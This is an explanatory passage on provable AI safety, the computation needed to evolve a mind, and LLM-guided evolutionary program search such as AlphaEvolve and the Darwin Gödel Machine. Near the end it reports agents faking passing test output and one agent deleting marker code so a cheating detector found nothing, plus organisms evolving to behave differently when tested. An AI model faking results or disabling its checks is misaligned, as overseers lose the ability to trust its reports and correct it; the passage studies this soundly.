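- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification in the world model. Other people can check the result.

If the AI itself is a neural network, one way to use it safely is to add a shield, a layer of explicit rules that checks each action the network proposes and blocks or corrects the unsafe ones.

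Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when a person is less than one metre away. In its world model, the sensors detect everyone, people move at no more than 2 metres per second, and the robot can stop within one second and one metre. The robot brakes whenever someone comes within 4 metres. Before it stops, the person can come 2 metres closer and the robot can travel 1, which leaves at least 1 metre between them. The proof is valid, but it doesn't protect someone running at 5 metres per second, because nobody in the model moves that fast.

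Dalrymple and colleagues would deal with this by making the model pessimistic. If it assumes that people may move at 10 metres per second, the robot has to brake at 12 metres. That protects the runner, but in a busy warehouse the robot would hardly move. They also suggest using several world models at once, and accepting a limit on the probability of harm where a full proof isn't possible. These options make the guarantee more realistic, though it still depends on at least one of the models being close to the truth.

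This is much harder for an AGI. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. If the system gives advice, those effects include what people do with it, which no known equations predict. The specification also has to define harm and what it means to cause it, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest defining harm separately for each context and using several specifications together. This approach is more promising for a system that controls a power station than for one that does whatever its users ask, so builders may have to give up some generality to get the guarantee.

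Their main reply is that testing also depends on assumptions, which are often harder to see. If a driverless car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably low, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might, for example, learn to drive more aggressively around it. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. A proof's assumptions are at least explicit, so people can argue about them and watch for cases where they fail.

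This reply is a convincing criticism of testing, but EURISKO illustrates a further problem with proofs. The Traveller rulebooks served as a world model of naval combat, and Lenat said any such model is "bound to be incomplete and have rough edges". A crew of 101 was a winning idea only inside that model. If an AI picks the plan that does best in a world model, it may pick one that works only because of the model's errors, and a verifier that uses the same model will approve it.

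### What machine-checked proofs now cover

Formal verification, which means proving by machine that a program meets a written specification, has long been too expensive for almost all software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code. He expected language models to change this, since they can keep generating proofs until the proof checker accepts one. But in May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production use.

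That October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

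The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test uses a small program, called an entry point, to pass the input to some of a library's functions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, or about two per library. They show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Fuzzing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than a hundred million digits.

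The guarantee doesn't cover functions that the test programs never call, or larger inputs. It holds for mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so a real chip that departs from its model could still fail. It also doesn't show that the results are correct. An image library that turned every photograph black could pass, unless an assertion checked the picture. The seL4 proof was stronger here because it showed that the code does what a detailed specification of the system requires. The cost has fallen, but comparing 123 libraries with one kernel exaggerates how much.

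Proofs that take less work make the verifier in guaranteed safe AI more practical, and could help engineers secure the ordinary software around an AI. But people still have to supply the world model and the specification. Engineers could prove that the program running a language model never crashes, and the model could still give someone dangerous advice, because nobody knows how to define dangerous advice in terms of the contents of a computer's memory.

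## What would it take to evolve a mind on a computer?

Symbolic AI depends on people writing down what they know, but an evolutionary search needs much less from its builders. They only have to be able to tell a better candidate from a worse one, and the search finds better candidates by trial and error. A process of this kind produced human beings, which is the main reason to think it could produce a mind on a computer. It is harder to say how much computation that would take.

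### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Suppose a hiker wants to fill a rucksack with the most useful gear, up to a limit of 9 kg. The choices are a tent (4 kg, worth 10 points), a stove (2 kg, 5 points), a rope (3 kg, 4 points), a camera (2 kg, 3 points) and food (3 kg, 8 points).

A genetic algorithm starts with an encoding, which turns each candidate into a string that the computer can cut and change. Here the string has five bits, one for each item in the order above, with 1 for "pack it" and 0 for "leave it". The fitness function adds up the points of the packed items, but gives zero to any bag over 9 kg. The computer begins with four random strings:

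| String | Contents | Weight | Fitness | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10100 | tent, rope | 7 kg | 14 | 41% |
| B: 01001 | stove, food | 5 kg | 13 | 38% |
| C: 00110 | rope, camera | 5 kg | 7 | 21% |
| D: 11110 | all but food | 11 kg | 0 | 0% |

The next step is selection, in which the computer draws parents at random. Each string's chance of being drawn is proportional to its fitness, and the same string can be drawn more than once. Suppose the computer draws A and B as one pair and A and C as another.

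Crossover cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps their ends. Cutting A and B after the second bit gives 10001 and 01100. Cutting A and C after the third gives 10110 and 00100. Mutation then flips each bit with a small probability, say one in twenty, or about one flip among the four children's twenty bits. If the last bit of 00100 flips, that child becomes 00101.

In the replacement step, the four children take their parents' places. Their scores are 18, 9, 17 and 12, so the average has risen from 8.5 to 14 and the best score from 14 to 18. The best possible bag, 11001, scores 23 and now differs from the top child by only one bit. Many versions of the algorithm also keep the best parent, so that a good solution isn't lost by chance.

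Five items allow only 32 possible bags, so a computer could try them all, but a hundred items allow about 10³⁰, and a search that builds on partial successes becomes worthwhile.

The example's score is also badly designed. String D got zero for being 2 kg too heavy, although it included the tent and the stove, which the best bag needs. Subtracting a few points for each extra kilogram would have kept those bits in the population. Selection can act only on differences in the score, and much of the builder's skill therefore goes into grading failed candidates.

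### Evolving programs and neural networks

A genetic algorithm can only evolve what its encoding can represent, so a string that describes a rucksack can only evolve into a description of another rucksack. To evolve a mind, builders need an encoding that could represent one, and the main candidates are programs and neural networks.

In the late 1980s and 1990s, the computer scientist John Koza developed genetic programming, which evolves whole programs. He encoded a program as a tree in which each branch is a complete piece of calculation. Crossover swaps entire branches, because cutting a program's text at a random point would usually leave something that doesn't run. Suppose the goal is a formula that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 6 and 12. The program (x × x) + 1 gives 2, 5 and 10, a total error of 3. The program 3 × x gives 3, 6 and 9, a total error of 4. If crossover swaps the 1 in the first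 program with the x in the second, one child is (x × x) + x, which is correct for all three numbers. The other is 3 × 1, which is worse than either parent and will probably leave no offspring.

Neuroevolution applies selection to neural networks. The string being evolved may list only the network's weights, or it may also record which units connect to which, so that the wiring evolves too. Neuroevolution changes weights at random and keeps the networks that do well, whereas deep learning calculates from each error which way to adjust every weight. Neuroevolution is far slower for large networks, since a single score carries very little information about a billion weights. But it works when nobody can calculate those adjustments, for example when the only result is whether a simulated animal survived.

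Evolving a mind on a computer doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it does require an environment in which general cleverness works better than a fixed trick, and a fitness function that detects it. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* thought that this was much harder than finding the computing power. Nobody has worked out which series of problems would let a general intelligence beat a collection of specialised programs, or whether the simulated creatures would have time to learn before the test. Estimates of the computing power required leave this problem out.

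### The argument from nature

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared human intelligence to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) identifies two different claims in his argument.

One claim is that if a blind process found intelligence, good designs can't be too rare, so engineers will probably find one too, by whatever method. This depends on engineers being clever enough, and evolution provides no evidence of that. Someone who is already confident enough in engineers doesn't need the example of evolution.

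The other claim is that if computers become fast enough to repeat the work of natural selection, running genetic algorithms on them will produce comparable results, including minds like ours. Only this claim supports evolution as a route to AGI. The comparison with flight better fits the claim about difficulty, because the Wright brothers designed their aeroplane rather than evolving it. The claim about genetic algorithms also depends on how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's work, which people can try to estimate.

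### Counting the neurons

Shulman and Bostrom leave out everything that happened before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. Engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, though evolution may have spent much of its effort there. They then count neurons instead of animals, because the expensive part of measuring fitness is probably running the brains. Their estimate has four factors:

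- The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each of them the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is deliberately generous, makes 10²⁴ neurons.
- Birds, reptiles, mammals and tiny crustaceans might raise the total to 10²⁵. People barely count: before farming, all human brains together had fewer than 10¹⁸.
- A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second of simulated time. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed ones up to 10,000 times more. Models that treat groups of neurons together may need only one to ten operations per neuron.
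- Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing multiplies the speed required by 10⁹.

The published estimate is that evolving a mind would take a computer performing between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year. The upper figure follows from the estimate's factors, but multiplying their smallest values gives about 10³⁴, a thousand times the published lower figure. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add about fifteen factors of ten, which reaches only the bottom of the published range.

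Bostrom returned to the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A participant in the reading group gives the book's range as 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ "FLOPS-years". One FLOPS-year is one operation per second for a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ operations.

The best-known estimate since then comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who was trying to predict when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, Cotra used several biological quantities as guesses at the computation needed to train such a system, and weighted each one. She gave 10% to the "evolution anchor", the total computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that the calculation multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ creatures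 alive at any moment, then by 10⁴ operations per second for each creature, typically a nematode (a tiny worm). The product is 10⁴¹ operations.

With the simple 1,000-operation neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's method gives about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, roughly 3,000 times Cotra's figure. If each of Cotra's worms has 302 neurons, like one well-studied nematode, Cotra's estimate assumes about a thirtieth as many neurons in total, about a thirtieth as much computation per neuron, and a period about a third as long. Given the uncertainty, the two estimates could easily have been further apart, but both rest on rough counts of small animals and a guess about how much detail in a neuron matters.

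For comparison, the largest known training run, for GPT-6 Astra, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data, which uses a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI. The database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, published range | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10²⁴ |
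| Bostrom's 2014 book, as the reading group gives it | 3 × 10³⁷ to 3 × 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁴ |

Training computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a training run would reach Cotra's figure in about 22 years. The growth almost certainly can't continue that long, because much of it has come from spending more money. Cotra expected the price of computation to stop falling after a millionfold drop. Even if that whole drop were still to come, spending on one run would also have to rise a hundred-million-fold to reach the figure.

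Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ from birth to age 32. Training Astra took nearly a thousand times as many. A leading company can therefore already pay for far more computation than a brain performs while growing up, but not for enough to simulate the evolution that produced a brain able to learn.

### What could lower the bill

Natural selection favored intelligence only when it helped animals reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so a cleverer animal often leaves fewer offspring. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection acted on parasites and the immune systems that fight them. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on a design that no small change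 improves. An engineer could avoid much of this waste by selecting directly for intelligence with increasingly difficult tests. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures.

A participant in the reading group estimated some of the savings. An hour-long, carefully designed test might measure a creature's fitness as well as its whole life in nature does, saving about five factors of ten. Better mutation rates might save a few more factors of ten. The largest saving, perhaps ten factors of ten, would come from training methods that calculate how to improve many parameters at once, as deep learning does.

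If the reductions of five and ten orders of magnitude both held in full, Cotra's estimate would fall to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, less than Astra's training used. But most of that reduction comes from replacing random variation with calculated adjustments, which is mostly deep learning. Some projects mix the two approaches, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model suggests the mutations. Such a search draws on what the model learned from people, so it doesn't test whether selection alone can produce intelligence.

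Progress in deep learning doesn't automatically reduce the computation needed to evolve a mind. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, reports that better algorithms have made AI training about three times more efficient each year, whereas Cotra expected a gain of about 30%. The actual gains came from methods for training large neural networks, and nobody has shown that search by mutation and selection improves at a similar rate.

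### What could raise it

The estimates above cover only the computation needed to simulate brains, and leave out the environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees, touches and eats, so a simulation has to calculate that too.

How much computation the simulated environment adds depends on its detail. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹. But that is one copy of the game for 10²¹ worms. A fairer comparison would give the environment as much computation as the brains. Cotra's figures imply 10²⁵ operations per second for all brains together, and the same amount for the environment would be about 2 × 10¹⁰ per second for every square metre of the Earth's surface. This would only double the total computation and could support quite a rich simulation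 everywhere, but it would leave only 10,000 operations per second for each worm's surroundings.

Simulating every atom would take far more computation. One blogger's estimate, which Ahuja and Schmidt review, multiplies 10¹⁰ people by 10²⁸ atoms each, by a million to cover other life and the environment, and by 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is 10⁶⁰ operations if each atom takes one operation per second, which is much too low because atoms affect one another. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such a detailed simulation would be necessary. An artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature, much of which rewards fast reflexes and good eyesight. Robots could evolve in the real world without a simulated environment, but they would have to live in real time, and repeating the important stages might take millions of years.

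Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to find the simplest adequate environment and gave up. They noticed that once a researcher starts shrinking the world and its population, the estimate depends on a guess about what might have been enough rather than on what evolution actually did.

Ege Erdil estimated an upper bound on the computation evolution could have used by treating the whole Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit. At the temperature of outer space, the Earth's yearly energy supply would be enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil then lowered this figure to account for the Earth's warmth, the inefficiency of real physical systems, the many erasures in one arithmetic operation, and energy that had nothing to do with evolution. That left 10³⁶ operations a year, or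 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰, which they consider a better upper bound.

Ahuja and Schmidt's figure is an upper bound on the computation that living things performed. They accept that a computer may need far more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used, so the figure does not limit the resources a computer would need to repeat evolution.

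### Did evolution get lucky?

All of these estimates assume that one run of evolution would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth series of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. In the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. The inhabitants of that planet would still look back on a history that led to intelligence, as we do, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to observe them. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and it means that our existence may tell us very little about how hard intelligence was to evolve.

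This affects how much computation is needed, because a builder can't count on the same luck. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, the builder should expect to simulate about a million planets, and 10⁴¹ operations become 10⁴⁷. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil thought a larger correction was unlikely, based on a model of how often civilisations arise. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no method yet suggested for reducing the computation would be enough.

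Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people exist, each in a numbered room: ten if it lands heads, a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in those ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for worlds with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

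Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly supports the optimists. A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us, so it starts with an advantage of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, which no biological evidence could overcome. It is hard to accept that a question in biology could be settled this way. The same reasoning would also make us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if we initially gave that any chance at all. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that intelligence evolved is no evidence either way, because every evolved intelligence observes it. We would then have to look for evidence in the details of evolution.

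The most useful evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from traits that evolved outside our own ancestry, because our existence did not require them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, also use tools. If evolving these abilities from a simple nervous system had needed extraordinary luck, they would be unlikely to appear on several branches.

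This is good evidence, but only about the steps between the first neurons and animals as intelligent as crows. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and the evolution of nervous systems may have been the improbable step. They may also have inherited something less obvious that helped, just as eyes evolved many times but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. No species besides ours has reached human-level intelligence, perhaps because getting there from a crow's level is hard, or because the first species to do so takes over the planet and prevents a second. A crow's brain might also work in a way that evolution could not have extended much further, as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without being a step towards general intelligence.

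The timing of human evolution gives separate evidence about how much luck intelligence required. A step in evolution is "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which the Earth can support life. On planets that get through every hard step in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly over that period, however unlikely each one was. If *n* hard steps all happened, the chance that the last one fell within the first 80% of the period is 0.8ⁿ. The Earth seems to have had about a fifth of its habitable period left when people appeared. With seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished this early, and with a hundred, about one in five billion. Intelligence therefore probably didn't depend on many hard steps, but it could have depended on a few, and the calculation doesn't limit how unlikely each of those was. The physicist Brandon Carter argued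 from the same timing that intelligence is probably rare, because if it usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared on Earth much sooner.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, the model also implies that there was probably no more than one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Together with the evidence from crows and octopuses, this suggests that if luck was involved, most of it came early, with the origin of life, complex cells or the first neurons. Engineers can skip life and cells and would start with simplified artificial neurons. In 2012 it was reasonable to worry that these left out something essential, but that worry is much weaker now that networks of them can prove major mathematical theorems.

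## What does evolutionary search produce, and can it be steered?

Evolving a mind from scratch would take more computing power than anyone has, but evolutionary search became a practical tool once engineers let language models write the mutations. A random change to a working program nearly always breaks it. A language model trained on a lot of code writes changes that a programmer might try, so many more of the candidates are worth scoring. So far, this approach has produced programs for narrow tasks with measurable results, including improving other AI systems.

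### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) showed that evolutionary program search with a large language model could beat mathematicians' best results. It applied Google DeepMind's FunSearch to the cap set problem, which uses a grid with three positions in every direction and lines that wrap round at the edges. The problem is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the answer is four. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions, and in eight the number of possibilities has more than 700 digits.

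The researchers wrote a simple program that starts with no points and keeps adding the allowed point with the highest priority. Only the function that assigns the priorities evolved. It began by giving every point the same one, and FunSearch then repeated these steps:

1. The database holds working programs in separate groups, called islands. The computer picks an island and takes two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
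2. It puts both into a prompt, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and adds the heading of a version 2 for the language model to write.
3. It runs the new program, discards it if it takes too long or breaks the rules, and otherwise stores it with its score, here the number of points it managed to place.
4. From time to time it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. The islands keep the population varied, so that one early success doesn't take over.

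After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known set of its kind. It also produced readable code, and on a related problem the researchers noticed that an evolved program divided twelve coordinates into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any one group left the solution unchanged. They then searched only for solutions with that symmetry, which improved the result far more than the program had alone.

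AlphaEvolve follows the same loop but can edit a whole codebase. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast Gemini model proposes many ideas, a stronger one proposes fewer but better ideas, and the scores determine which programs appear in later prompts.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Google also uses programs AlphaEvolve produced, including a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7%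 of the company's computing resources worldwide. A 23% faster matrix routine cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the system helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88% of electricity-grid problems, up from 14%. Anyone can check the mathematical results by calculation, but the figures about Google's own systems come only from Google.

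All of this depends on an evaluator that can score a candidate automatically, and writing a good one can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Their problems were well defined, whereas nobody has a way to score general intelligence automatically.

### How much of the work does evolution do?

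A search like AlphaEvolve combines a capable model, a reliable score and a scheme for managing a population. Only the population scheme is distinctively evolutionary, and in 2026 several groups tested how much it adds.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two crude methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Random sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling requests a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and requests another batch. It ignores the programs' scores until the end.

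Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's own tests, and sequential sampling did so on six. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. On ten programming contest problems, with each method limited to 50 programs per problem, each of these two simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

The choices people made before the search started mattered more than the search method. In one problem, where the goal is to make a bound as low as possible, every method improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the computer could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found a known record for packing circles into a square in three out of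 three runs with the advice and one out of three without it.

Crude sampling did not match AlphaEvolve on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, while both crude methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so its evolutionary search may not explain the gap. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that evolution helps, because it reports that the system got worse results without its evolutionary part.

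Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, give a reason to distrust many such comparisons. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with forty separate runs of 200 steps for each. On a task about moving data cheaply between cloud providers, the method with the worst average result ranked first when they compared only each method's best run of forty. Their paper compares evolutionary methods with one another and draws no conclusion about plain sampling. But it weakens the individual results of Gideoni's group, which had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. The group's overall pattern is more reliable because it holds across several kinds of task.

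Another option is to let the language model run the search. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a database of every earlier attempt and let it decide what to try next. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code on its own. On eleven standard tasks, it matched or beat every system that used the same model. The agent could still use evolutionary rules to choose which attempts to build on, so the result is evidence against fixing those rules in advance, not against learning from earlier attempts.

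More structure can even make results worse. In *The Little Scientist*, Travis Smith (2026) had a model follow the scientific method. In every round, it stated a hypothesis, made a prediction, ran a test and compared the result with the prediction. Seven of ten versions failed to beat independent samples from the same model, and the full procedure did worse than those samples while costing seven to eight times as much. Smith concludes that progress came from sampling and selection, and that systems like AlphaEvolve were right to rely on populations. The experiment is better evidence for selection than for populations, since the best version saw only the problem, the required format and the last attempt.

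Selection by an automatic score clearly contributes, because without it nobody could pick the one good program out of a million. Managing a population seems to help in some long searches but to add little in short ones. Most of the skill in writing promising candidates comes from the language model, so AlphaEvolve's success is weak evidence that evolution alone could produce general intelligence.

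### Open-ended search and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Biological evolution had no target, yet it kept producing new kinds of creature. Researchers who study open-endedness try to build programs that do the same. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would search for network architectures, learning methods and training environments all at once. Nobody knows how to design by hand the challenges that reward general intelligence, but a search that includes environments would generate them.

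Such a search needs some way to tell progress from change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 definition by Edward Hughes and colleagues, under which a system is open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Television static isn't learnable, because watching more of it never helps anyone predict the next frame, and a music box with ten tunes stops being novel once the listener knows them all. By this standard, AlphaEvolve is open-ended only within limits, since people choose the problem and the score, and the search can't change either.

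The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune built with colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, evolves the code of a coding agent. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. In practice, most changes can't be proven to be improvements, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

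It starts with an archive of one agent, a language model with two simple tools. In each round the computer picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores below its parent.

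After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included a tool for editing single passages instead of whole files, and a procedure for making several attempts and picking the best. When Zhang and colleagues let only the original agent make modifications, progress soon slowed. Without the archive, one bad modification held back the later ones. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

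When a newer language model replaced the original, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%, so the gains did not come only from fitting the test. Evolution improved the agent's tools and working methods, but it did not change the language model, which people had already trained, or the rules for choosing parents.

Some agents also produced false evidence of success. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote what looked like test output showing that every test had passed, although none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* adds that this text stayed in the agent's working record, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

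Zhang and colleagues then tried to evolve agents that did not fake tool use. They had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. A detector checked for these markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would show that the model was imitating tool use, and the agent lost points if any turned up. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, which its instructions had told it to leave alone. The detector then found nothing, although the false test runs continued. The group discovered this by reading the changes stored in the archive. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents because this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

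One remedy they suggest is to keep part of the system where the agents can't modify it, which is also how Lenat dealt with EURISKO's self-promoting heuristic. The choice of that part matters more in later systems, because more of the rest can change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 successor in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by all its descendants, so a mediocre agent with excellent descendants counts as a success.

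*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, describes a single agent that can rewrite its own memory, tools and selection rules during a search. The agent came first on all ten tasks of a programming-contest benchmark and beat one of the evolutionary methods in Oved's study by 20.5% on average. The official scoring method and the number of attempts stay fixed, so the agent can change how it searches but not what counts as a good result.

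### High scores the designers did not intend

Selection keeps whatever scores well, whether or not the designer had it in mind. Scoring well on the stated measure in an unintended way is called specification gaming, and people who evolve programs have seen it for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues, contains many examples:

- Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast over the ground. Instead of growing useful limbs, some grew into tall, rigid towers that simply fell over and picked up speed on the way down.
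- A system for repairing faulty programs worked on one that was supposed to sort lists. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, so the repaired program returned an empty list, which is never out of order.
- Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test. When he made those inputs look like the normal ones, they evolved to speed up only at random, so that some of them always got through.

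Ofria's organisms were unaware of being tested. Selection removed those that behaved the same way everywhere and left those that happened to behave differently under test. A breeder who removes every candidate that fails a safety check may accidentally select for candidates that behave differently when checked.

Lehman's group concludes that such surprises are common. Their collection can't be used to estimate how common, because the group gathered the stories through an open call, and people had little reason to submit stories about searches that worked as intended.

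Newer systems still do it. In one of Oved's tasks, programs had to schedule 100 database transactions so that all of them finished quickly. The evaluator checked that a schedule listed no transaction twice but not that it listed every one. The winning program scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Only two of the forty runs produced such a program, but more search makes a flaw in the score more likely to decide the outcome. If each run has a one-in-twenty chance of finding the loophole, a researcher who does one run will probably never see it, while one who does forty and keeps the best has about an 87% chance of ending up with it.

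The transaction program exploited a gap in the scoring, but the agent that removed the markers disabled part of the scoring, which comes close to reward tampering. A better evaluator would have helped in both cases. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found and closed loopholes in several evaluators from earlier studies, but someone had to notice each loophole first.

### Selected for one thing, wanting another

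Even if the score measured exactly what the designers wanted, selection could still produce a mind that wants something else. Human beings are the standard example. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, but the brains it produced don't want to spread genes, and for most of history nobody knew that genes existed. People want sex, food, friendship and the company of their children because those desires led to more descendants in the past.

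In the ancestral environment, wanting sex and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour, so selection did little to favour one desire over the other. The difference became important only after the environment changed, and by then humans were clever enough to exploit it with contraception. Couples who use contraception satisfy their desire for sex but leave fewer descendants. Many of the richest countries, which could feed the most children, have birth rates too low to keep their populations stable.

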